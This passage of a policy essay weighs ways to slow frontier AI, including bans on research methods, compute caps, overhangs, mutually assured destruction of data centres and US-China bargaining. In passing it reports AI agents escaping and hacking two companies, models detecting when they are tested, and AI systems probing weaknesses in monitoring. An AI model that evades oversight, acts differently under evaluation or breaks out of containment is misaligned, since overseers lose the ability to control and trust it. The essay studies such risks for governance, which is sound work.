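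Article VIII would stop the second design even though it might make AI safer, because a more efficient method also brings superintelligence closer. Plan A could allow that design and reject the other two, but only if the Consortium's experts could tell the three designs apart before anyone used them in a large training run.

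## Why algorithm restrictions are hard to define and enforce

Those three designs would be hard to tell apart, because a single discovery can make AI both safer and more capable. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, partly to discourage harmful replies. But people also prefer cleverer answers, so the same ratings reward ability. Similarly, a method that let weak AI systems check the work of stronger ones would help people supervise the stronger systems and give developers a better signal for training them.

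### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one ability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on tests that researchers used to measure safety, where 100% means the rankings are the same and 0% means they are unrelated.

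Scores on two common tests of how well a model does what people want had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general ability. Pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A developer could therefore have reported progress on alignment simply by training a larger model.

Later studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, found a much less consistent link between capability and safety. Across the first 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 (0 means no relation). It weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added 19 newer models, and it averaged close to zero among models from the same company. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, more capable models generally behaved more safely, though some still acted on assumptions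 they hadn't checked. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several other tests on which more capable models were easier to manipulate or misbehaved more on their own.

Officials therefore couldn't assume that a method which raises ability makes models either safer or more dangerous, and would have to measure its effects. The studies are also only indirect evidence about research, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways, not the effects of a single method. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be independent of ability. Officials enforcing a research ban would have to make a harder prediction, about work that nobody had done yet.

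Some safety research may also need better models. Some researchers think faults such as deception appear only in the most capable systems, so a ban on improving those systems would stop part of the work on their faults. Others think smaller models are good enough for most of this research.

### Who would draw the line

In an online discussion of the draft treaty, a co-author said they didn't have good answers about what the details of Article VIII should be. A reader had suggested some tests. Researchers might have to declare one specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or inspectors could copy a system into a different field and ban it if it still worked well.

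The Transformer could have passed one of these tests and failed the other. Its inventors built it to translate text, so they could honestly have declared a specific task. It would have failed the copying test, because the same design is now used to write software and analyse images. But inspectors could have run that test only after the Transformer was invented, when they could at most have stopped it from spreading.

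Scher and colleagues would have officials settle such cases one by one, as the US agency in charge of nuclear secrets does. This is reasonable for the largest projects. OpenAI's work on its next general-purpose model is clearly not drug discovery, so a ban could stop it without a precise boundary. The boundary would matter most for small teams and unfamiliar approaches, which inspectors would also have the most trouble finding.

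Plan A has a similar gap. In its scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after release. This would be very valuable, but safety testers examine a model before release and would miss any ability it picked up later. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators don't, and China agrees only after the two presidents shout at and threaten each other.

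The critical essay *AI 2040* objects that this is just bargaining by force, which international agreements are supposed to limit. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't always win. A Plan A co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The co-author argued that case-by-case bargaining over public research would still improve on the present, when governments often don't know what companies are doing.

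The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. Each would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy, without knowing how they would settle the first serious dispute. The critic also doubts that both would accept any procedure, since any rule for breaking ties would favour one of them. If the critic is right, a better draft could not fix the gap.

### Finding research that leaves little trace

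A small team can do banned research on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a ban but leaves open which research the ban should cover. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and about half of the inventions that Barnett studied needed no more than one such cluster.

Inspectors could most easily enforce algorithm restrictions at a known company that mostly obeys the law. They could station auditors there, demand its records and use software to scan its code. They could also require researchers to work on monitored computers in secure offices without their phones. Nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies already use some of these measures. A government could also use them to suppress legitimate research or watch its critics. None of these measures would reveal a laboratory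 that inspectors didn't know about.

For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective. Rewards might help. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose that each of n people has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and that they decide independently:

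chance that somebody reports it = 1 − 0.99^n

If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 87% for a team of 200 and about 10% for a team of ten. The 1% is invented, and members of a small, loyal team might be even less likely to talk.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors may already interview staff under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. But a researcher with a secret would lie, and lie detectors don't solve this. The CIA requires all its staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests work for screening. Even a fairly good test would flag many innocent people. If ten of 5,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a test that catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people would flag eight violators and 499 innocent researchers.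 Inspectors could use the results to decide whom to investigate further, but it would be unjust to punish anyone on that basis.

Supporters' best argument for monitoring researchers is that few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. His estimate is about who can run a huge project with today's methods, so it is much weaker evidence about who might invent a new approach. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

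A ban could still greatly reduce frontier AI research without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut this work to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because investors would leave and most researchers don't want to risk prison. He calls the figure speculative. It seems plausible for companies, which need investors, offices and customers. The estimate is little help in predicting how much work would continue if a government ordered the research itself and protected the people doing it.

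### Checking methods at the data centre

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so even a secret team with its own small cluster would want a large data centre to test its method. Inspectors would then have another chance to detect it by comparing the team's training code with the list of approved methods. Software could do most of the checking and report only possible violations, which would protect the company's other secrets.

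Scher considers this check especially valuable, and it is probably the most reliable part of the scheme. But it has three weaknesses. Improvements in training data are harder to spot than new code, and officials would struggle even to define them. A developer might fool the software that reads the code. And a government with its own hidden data centre wouldn't submit any code.

Inspectors could also test finished models and ask developers to explain any that were unexpectedly capable. But researchers can't yet closely predict how capable a model will be from its training run, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

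### When AI systems do the research

Most of these checks depend on researchers being human. Inspectors can interview people, prosecutors can threaten them with prison, and rival governments can offer them asylum, but none of this works on a copy of a model. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will still need chips but will no longer need human experts.

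In the earlier example, a project that once took 200 people might then need only ten people and thousands of copies of a model. The yearly chance that somebody reports it would fall from 87% to about 10%. The scarcity of people who can advance the frontier would also help inspectors less, because the project would no longer have to recruit any of them.

The chips would also be hard to find, because some smaller models run on ordinary home computers and Barnett's figures suggest the experiments might need few chips.

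One answer is to stop developers from building AI that can do AI research. Scher's example is a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and rejects models that score too high on tests of AI research. Such a rule would be expensive, because writing software is among the most valuable things current models do. It also wouldn't affect capable models that people had already copied, and nobody can yet prove from a failed test that a model lacks an ability.

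Governments could instead let monitored chips run only approved models, or use software to scan everything the models read and write for signs of banned research. People would probably object less to this scanning than to having their own work read, so in this respect AI systems doing research are easier to control than human researchers. In a declared data centre, inspectors could in principle see every word these systems wrote. However, users might disguise the work, and scanning would give little assurance unless it covered nearly all the chips that could run a model capable of the banned research.

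Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for a research ban, because they can run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. Such a ban would therefore need good control of chips, even though it is meant to cover what a compute cap misses.

### Sharing results or keeping them secret

Plan A would require companies to publish their methods. One of its critics would instead make sharing them a crime, and would also ban new AI laboratories and new fundraising for existing ones. He thinks the world would be safer if OpenAI kept its discoveries to itself.

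A defender of Plan A replied that the plan already slows the search for new methods by steering companies towards larger training runs and removing the profit from secret discoveries. The critic answered that this profit was never the main cause of progress, so removing it wouldn't help much. AI has kept improving quickly even though the leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret, which is some evidence against the critic's view. But researchers at these companies change jobs and talk to one another, so secrecy has never been tried as strictly as the critic proposes.

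Secrecy has held back a rival's research at least once. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists in the United States began withholding results on nuclear fission in 1940. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A rival today could check a promising AI method much more easily, often within days on a few chips. Keeping a method secret might therefore delay a rival for less time, especially if the rival already had a hint of what to try.

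Secrecy also makes violations harder to detect. According to Cotra's essay for Planned Obsolescence, several AI companies have reported accidentally training on their models' written reasoning, which many companies say they want to limit. Outsiders know about these mistakes only because the companies chose to report them. In METR's first exercise with an evaluator embedded in a company, only one METR employee could know the details, and for three weeks he had to hide them from his manager. He couldn't ask his colleagues whether something looked suspicious.

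If a company's records were public, it would have to fool every expert who might examine them, including those at rival companies, in order to cheat. If only a few overworked auditors saw the records, the company would only need to learn what they usually check. But making the records public would also let people running a covert project read them.

Whether secrecy or openness is better depends on what the rule forbids. If nearly all research on general-purpose AI is illegal, the public has little lawful work to examine, so secrecy reduces oversight less. If research continues and only the use of dangerous methods is illegal, regulators need outside experts to tell them which methods those are. Secrecy therefore suits the plan by Scher and colleagues, who propose it, and openness suits the AI Futures Project's plan. A government that allowed the research but kept it secret would have to rely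 on a small group of insiders to judge every new method.

### What American courts might allow

In the United States, courts could strike down a ban on publishing AI research because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and a treaty can't override it. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably covers algorithms but not weights. People write, read and discuss algorithms, but they don't communicate through weights, which are lists of several hundred billion numbers.

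The main precedent for restricting software comes from cryptography. In the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed with him that the program was speech. The case ended without a Supreme Court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

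Mark and Scher expect courts to protect university research most firmly, because of a long tradition of academic freedom. Company research would probably get some protection too. A government could try to avoid the strongest legal objection by exempting universities, but then a university team could legally publish an algorithm as important as the Transformer.

A ban on publication would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

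A paper about a training method would rarely meet that test, because someone would have to read it, obtain the chips and train a model, and the model would then have to do serious harm. Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that AI had not been shown to cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear bomb, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would give the government better evidence that the danger is real. But the hacking of two companies falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation, and a published paper didn't cause the attack.

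A rule about using a method would fare better in court. Mark and Scher examine a licensing system in which developers need approval before training or releasing a model. Courts can accept such a system even if it restricts some speech, as long as officials apply clear standards, decide promptly and must justify refusals, and developers can challenge their decisions in court. The government would have an easier case if the rule addressed what a model can do, such as escape human control, rather than the opinions it expresses.

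The harm wouldn't have to be immediate either. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that they were about to attack. Lower courts have allowed restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactors and on files for making guns, because of what the software could do.

This favours a list of approved methods for large training runs over a ban on writing about new ones. An outright ban on development would be legally riskier than a licensing requirement because it is closer to a prior restraint. Scher also helped write the draft treaty, so the doubts raised in the paper about secrecy rules carry more weight than the prediction that licensing would survive a court challenge. Both are still predictions, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech.

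A licensing agency would also have to work quickly. No existing agency has clear, broad authority to restrict AI development, and recent Supreme Court decisions mean Congress would have to grant it explicitly. A major new rule can then take 90 days of White House review, up to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, not counting the time to write it. Over those eight months, algorithmic efficiency would double if it grows 3× a year, or rise about 4.5-fold if it grows 10× a year. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps, which would also give the public less chance to object to a bad rule.

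### The nuclear comparison

The law on nuclear secrets is the closest American precedent for a broad ban on publication, and courts have hardly tested it. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, accepting that the danger met the strict test for blocking publication in advance. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. No higher court has ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

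The leak did little visible harm, because a reader who understood the design still had no plutonium or enriched uranium. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have any. Secrecy may have helped limit their spread, but the scarcity of the materials probably mattered more.

Encryption had no such second barrier, because anyone with a computer could use a published program. Businesses also wanted encryption, and by the end of the 1990s the United States had largely stopped treating it as a weapon.

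If a training method that needs 100,000 chips leaks, inspectors can still monitor the chips, much as they can monitor nuclear material after a bomb design leaks. A method that needs only sixteen chips is more like an encryption program, which people can run on ordinary computers once it is published. Governments would most want to suppress such a method because a compute cap can't contain it, but they would have few other ways to control it after publication.

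## What builds up under each limit, and what happens if it ends

Anyone with enough chips can break a ban on using a published method almost at once. If governments restrict algorithms but let factories keep making chips, stocks of chips also grow, and chip owners can switch them to previously forbidden work as soon as the restriction ends. Policy researchers call such a stock of chips or methods an overhang.

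### Chips, methods or both

Restricting algorithms while chips accumulate creates a compute overhang. Capping compute while research continues creates an overhang of methods, because laboratories keep finding techniques they are allowed to use only in small training runs. Plan A creates both, because the world's stock of chips grows and companies must publish even the methods that the Consortium then bans.

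Under Plan A, the chips in an overhang would serve customers and train permitted models. But their owners could redirect them to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

A cap on training runs can also produce a compute overhang. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, factories could keep making chips for inference as long as inspectors knew where each one went. The dangerous system in the earlier example needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could train it in under ten months if its government abandoned the cap. The same data centre would need 11 days if methods had improved 3× a year for three years by then. The draft's ban on research would hold back the methods, but chips would still accumulate unless their number was also limited.

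The two kinds of overhang multiply. Suppose a country has 100 times as many chips as it had when a deal began, and banned methods would make training ten times as efficient. If it left the deal, it could train with 1,000 times the effective compute it had at the start.

### How fast a delayed explosion could go

Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in July 2026 that if Plan A broke down, the intelligence explosion that followed could be far more dangerous than if nobody had signed a deal. He likens the new chips to dry tinder that a city piles up while it holds a fire outside its gates. In the scenario, the deal stops rapid progress in methods in about 2030, when companies are close to an explosion. The world's computing power then grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year until 2033, which is about 5×, and by 0.1 to 0.3 powers of ten a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson adds up the exponents:

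2030 to 2033: 3 × 0.7 ≈ 2, so 100 times as much compute

2033 to 2040: 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 ≈ 2, so 100 times as much again

He assumes that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion 5 times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 5^2 = 25 times as fast as in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would be 5^4, or about 600, times as fast and would take less than a day. Kokotajlo gives a milder figure in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, saying that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033.

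The factor of 5 is the weakest part of the calculation. The AI Futures Project's figure, 6 with a range from 3.5 to 8, is for a single tenfold cut. Davidson applies a similar number to four successive tenfold increases, so any error compounds. The table shows how the result changes with the factor, and includes a factor of 2 to illustrate what would follow if compute mattered much less. The last column applies the same factor to a covert project with a hundredth of the chips the year-long explosion would have used.

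| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Year-long explosion, if the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 | Covert project with a hundredth of the 2030 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 months | 3 weeks | 4 years |
| 3.5× | 1 month | 2 days | 12 years |
| 5× | 2 weeks | 14 hours | 25 years |
| 6× | 10 days | 7 hours | 36 years |
| 8× | 6 days | 2 hours | 64 years |

If compute matters a great deal, the overhang is very dangerous, but a small hidden cluster would make slow progress. If compute matters little, the overhang adds less danger, but a hidden cluster could succeed within a few years. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest companies to get there in months. A real covert project would be faster than the last column suggests, because it could use methods that legal developers had published.

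Davidson's shortest times also run into the objection that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. If an AI system tries something in the outside world and has to wait a week for the result, more computing power won't shorten the week. Finding a way around the wait takes time too, because somebody has to check that the substitute works. Suppose that 5% of the original year, about 18 days, consists of such steps. At Davidson's speeds, the explosion would then take:

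in 2033: 18 days + 347 days ÷ 25 ≈ 32 days

in 2040: 18 days + 347 days ÷ 625 ≈ 19 days

The speed-up would be about 11-fold in 2033 and 19-fold in 2040, instead of 25-fold and 600-fold. The 5% is invented, because nobody has measured the real share. AI researchers might reduce that share by running slow steps side by side or replacing them with simulations. The objection is strong against the 2040 figure but much weaker against the 2033 one. Even if the objection is right, governments would have about a month to respond to developments that would otherwise have taken a year.

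More projects could also attempt an intelligence explosion, since companies and countries would keep acquiring chips and reading published methods during the 2030s. Davidson expects this to make the deal less stable. If a rival could reach superintelligence within a week of cheating, each government would be tempted to cheat first.

How much harm this adds depends on how dangerous an explosion would have been anyway. If it was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly increase the risk. Davidson contrasts this with a world where a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that world, the extra chips could cause the disaster the deal was meant to prevent.

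### How likely the deal is to fail

In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a Plan A co-author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would mean about 7% a year and 19% over the first three years. The co-author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or looks set to, at around 20%. These are personal judgements, but notable because they come from people who recommend the plan.

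The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The two countries may now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years. Because that treaty limited the weapons themselves, any new build-up starts from the numbers it allowed. Plan A would instead let chips multiply 10,000-fold and restrict how people used them, so if it broke down, both sides would be far better equipped to race than when they signed.

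### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes letting each country destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a similar idea, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They modelled it on nuclear deterrence and argued that such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Under Plan A, countries would agree in advance to make their own data centres easy to destroy.

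Kokotajlo describes two ways to let the US and China each cut off the other's new computing power, and would use both. New chips could need regular coded messages from the rival country, so that American chips would stop working if China stopped sending the messages, and vice versa. Each country would also build its new data centres close to the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis, China could seize the American sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before leaving so that China couldn't use them.

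This is meant to avoid missile strikes on data centres near Washington or Beijing, which could start a world war. Sites further from the rival would be easier for their owner to defend, so the two countries might fight over them or never destroy them. Kokotajlo accepts that even this arrangement could lead to war. One critic quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres in a place chosen because America could easily attack it. Kokotajlo replies that other countries might volunteer, since hosts would gain money and some power over the chips on their soil.

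Both countries would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction. Each stock would roughly match what that country had before the deal, so if the deal broke down, they would return to something like their old positions. They couldn't return completely, because everyone would still know the methods discovered in the meantime.

### Would anyone press the button?

Davidson doubts the threat would work. If detection takes several days, an explosion might already be over, or far enough along for the cheating country to save its models and research before losing its chips. A country with millions of expert-level AI systems could also use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so he would require AI systems everywhere to refuse that work.

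Kokotajlo replies that Plan A publishes the records of research data centres as the work happens, so rival companies and governments could object immediately. An auditor who visited once a month could miss a two-week explosion. Publication would help more against a company that did something alarming in the open than against Davidson's cheating government, which would try to corrupt the records before anyone read them.

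Officials would also have to agree on what the records meant. In the discussion below the critical essay *AI 2040*, its writer points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar stations that can detect incoming missiles, and each side knows the other can detect them. The warning of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, might come from a panel of experts who disagreed about unfamiliar research.

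A country that detected cheating would then have to act within days, against an opponent that might have prepared to defend its sites. Davidson suggests banning any military presence near the data centres. A third strong AI power would make this harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of America and the rest within reach of China, neither could destroy all of them alone. America would have to trust China to do its part, and China might side with Europe instead.

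His greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to destroy the chips even if it could. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. Here, the same fear would stop a country from punishing a cheat. If America broke the deal, China could destroy America's data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep them and join the race. Roughly, destroying them makes sense if:

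fall in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > loss from destroying the chips

If China expected the disaster to be ten times as bad as losing the chips, it should act only if this would cut the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points.

The loss from acting would grow every year. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a dividend from the AI economy supports the population. Davidson says destroying data centres wouldn't be enough if the cheating country could soon replace them. Its rival would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. He thinks industry would fight this far harder than Nvidia fought export controls on its chips.

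Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and says it should be. If destruction were cheap, countries might threaten it over a tariff. He wants them to reserve the threat for something they fear even more, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary bargaining. He also accepts that the threat could fail, for example if a new American president backs companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are uneasy but think it will probably be fine, so they don't destroy anything. Kokotajlo says the world would still be better off than today, because experts would have had years to study the technology and criticise the companies' arguments.

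That is a reasonable defence if the other governments hold back because the evidence of safety is good. They might also hold back because their economies can't survive without the chips, which would not be evidence of safety. In either case, the explosion would start with all the extra chips in place. Kokotajlo says he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and a very fast explosion would leave them little time to correct that mistake.

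To overcome hesitation, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would work only if the systems could recognise a violation with near certainty. Without a clear warning sign, they might destroy most of the world's economy over a misunderstanding.

A government might also destroy everyone's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical country whose economy depends less on chips and which would gain an advantage by destroying everyone's. An unstable leader might do it too. But the arrangement has one attraction for people who worry about concentrated power, because under Plan A whoever destroyed the chips would expect to lose too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, prefers it to schemes that let a few actors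 cut off their enemies and exempt themselves.

### Holding chips fixed instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If such a deal failed, countries would begin the race with roughly the chips they had when they signed, because new factories and data centres take a long time to build.

The AI Futures Project lists a freeze on the world's stock of chips among the variants that deserve a full scenario. The group concedes that a freeze would be easier to enforce than Plan A. Inspectors would look for construction sites and new chips, and wouldn't need to judge whether research was dangerous. Their job would also be easier because the stock wouldn't grow. Suppose inspectors can account for 99.5% of the world's chips. In 2030, the missing 0.5% is a small amount. If the total grows 100-fold by 2033 and inspectors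 do equally well, the missing 0.5% equals half of all the computing power that existed in 2030.

The main drawback of a chip freeze is that it could give up the safety advantage of large, familiar models over smaller ones that reason in ways people can't read. Kokotajlo suspects that much more of the danger comes from new kinds of AI than from bigger versions of the current kind. Growing compute also lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. If a readable model needs ten times as much compute as an unreadable one, developers under Plan A could make up the difference within a year or two. Under a chip freeze, they would have no new chips to make it up with. The public would also miss some of the economic benefits, because fewer chips would be available to run AI for ordinary work.

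Methods also leak to covert projects. Davidson would reduce this with better security and, like the AI Futures Project, by favouring methods of little use to anyone with few or different chips, but some methods would still leak.

He isn't sure which plan is safer, but would begin with fixed chips because that choice is easier to change. If unreadable models turned out to be hard to align, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If they began with Plan A and then found that they couldn't detect cheating or destroy data centres quickly, they would have to dismantle chips and factories that their economies relied on.

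Kokotajlo has the same concern but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He says "you can't really uninvent algorithms", whereas people can destroy a chip. Davidson is considering how easily governments could switch plans, while Kokotajlo is considering whether they could undo the progress already made. Kokotajlo's argument depends on governments being willing to destroy the chips. If they wouldn't, the extra chips are nearly as permanent as a published method, and Davidson's plan looks safer. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's plan "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it.

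### Breakout time

Arms-control experts compare limits by breakout time, meaning how long a country would need to get from what a deal allows to a weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at least a year away from a bomb. A limit gives real protection only if:

breakout time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

For AI, the equivalent of nuclear breakout time is the time from breaking the deal to having a dangerous system. It is harder to estimate than for a bomb, because each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about the same work, while each improvement in AI speeds up the next. So governments that want a year's warning would be wise to aim for two or three years.

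The table estimates what would happen if a country openly left the deal in 2033, using Davidson's assumption that an explosion beginning in 2030 would take a year. It leaves out fixed delays, and the ranking is more informative than the times.

| What the deal did from 2030 | What has built up by 2033 | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Capped training runs but let chips and methods grow | 100 times the chips, and better methods | Less than two weeks |
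| Restricted methods and let chips grow (Plan A) | 100 times the chips, and banned methods | Two weeks, or less with the banned methods |
| The same, but a rival destroys the new chips at once | Banned methods | Up to a year |
| Held chips fixed and let methods advance slowly (Davidson) | Better methods, already in use | Less than a year, depending on how far methods have advanced |
| Held chips fixed and banned research | Very little | About a year |

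The first row assumes that chips grow as fast as in Plan A. A cap on training runs would probably reduce demand for new chips, and the breakout time would then be longer. Plan A has either one of the shortest breakout times in the table or one of the longest, depending on whether a rival carries out its threat. Under the two plans with fixed chips, nobody has to make that decision in a crisis.

Governments could lengthen all these times by stopping earlier. If developers were three years from superintelligence when the deal began, the two weeks under Plan A would become about six. But researchers would then spend the pause studying weaker systems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, warns that lessons from such systems might not carry over to later ones, and that a pause that achieved little could leave the world worse off because more chips would have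 accumulated.

### The balance between the United States and China

Whether a deal limits chips or methods would also affect who was ahead when it ended. Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Their shares of the cold-storage stocks, which are based on the position before the deal, are 80% and 8%. China would also have every published method.

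If the deal failed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would therefore be far better placed to win a race than it is now. Davidson thinks its industrial strength might then make it dominant, which he fears would lead to a single global dictator. He still considers this a smaller danger than losing control of AI, and broadly supports Plan A.

If the two sides destroyed each other's new chips, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. That gives Beijing another reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, and Washington would know it. China would still know the latest methods, and probably the latest chip technology.

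A freeze on chips would instead preserve America's lead of about ten to one. Davidson wants a plan that changes the present balance less, and a freeze would do that, but China would have to agree to it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. He adds that Washington is most likely to refuse the things that would attract China to Plan A, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Two commentators quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* also doubt that China would accept permanent American superiority, and one of them expects America to insist on it. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but notes that many deals looked impossible until governments had enough reason to make them.

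The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks that China gains most by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. The institute also argues that AI shouldn't be treated like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and skilled people. The warning about China applies to any deal with weak inspections. The objection to counting is less persuasive against a chip freeze, which would count two of the inputs the institute lists.

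China's interest in a deal depends on whether it expects to lose without one. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that China is behind, so an enforced tie would benefit it. *AI 2040* expresses less certainty that China will stay behind, since China already leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much other manufacturing. A confident rising power might see no need for such an intrusive agreement. Kokotajlo replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, Washington might become the keener of the two.

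## How a safety-only cap turns into a capability cap

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay of 30 November 2026, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But he also asked governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If those improvements don't come, developers have to stop at the first of those levels, as they would under a capability cap, even though the rule bans no level outright.

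### A limit on risk implies a limit on ability

Let C be the capability of an AI system and S the quality of its safeguards, which include its training to behave well, the monitoring of its actions and the security of its weights. Regulators set a maximum risk, R_max, and permit any system that stays within it:

R(C, S) ≤ R_max

If risk rises with capability and falls with better safeguards, each value of S has a highest permitted capability, C*, at which the risk exactly reaches the limit:

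R(C*, S) = R_max

C* rises only when safeguards improve, so when they stop improving, C* stays fixed and the rule becomes a capability cap, even though nobody wrote it as one.

A made-up example shows how this could happen gradually. Suppose that one step of capability doubles the monthly risk of a disaster and one step of safeguards halves it:

monthly risk = 0.5% × 2^(C − S)

With a limit of 1% a month, the ceiling on capability, C*, is always S + 1. Suppose capability (C) and safeguards (S) both start at zero, and developers can add three steps of capability a year but only one step of safeguards. The rule has no effect for the first six months. Capability then reaches the ceiling at 1.5, and from that point developers can add capability only as fast as they add safeguards, which is one step a year. If work on safeguards then stopped permanently, capability would stay at 1.5.

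Risk doesn't have to rise with capability. The studies of AI agents described earlier found no consistent link between a model's capability and how often it misbehaves. But regulators also have to consider how much harm a misbehaving model could do and whether anyone would catch it. A model that seldom misbehaves but can hack into other companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July, may well be more dangerous than a less capable one that misbehaves every day. A more capable model can also get past existing safeguards, since a locked test environment that contains one model may not contain its successor. In that case, safeguards have to improve just to keep the ceiling where it is.

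Treating capability as one number is a simplification too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that narrow systems, or ones that don't pursue goals over long periods, might provide many of the same benefits without the usual worries about AI seeking power. A ceiling on general-purpose agents could leave such systems free to improve. But he suspects people would have to give up more than advocates of this approach hope.

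### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* names three abilities a society needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. In the formula, safety progress raises S, risk evaluation estimates R, and capability restraint keeps C at or below C*.

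Poor risk evaluation alone can lower the ceiling. If assessors think the true risk could be eight times their best estimate, and the law requires them to be cautious, the ceiling in the example falls by three steps. Better tests could raise it back by three steps without making any system safer. They could also reveal a danger that everyone had missed, which would lower the ceiling further.

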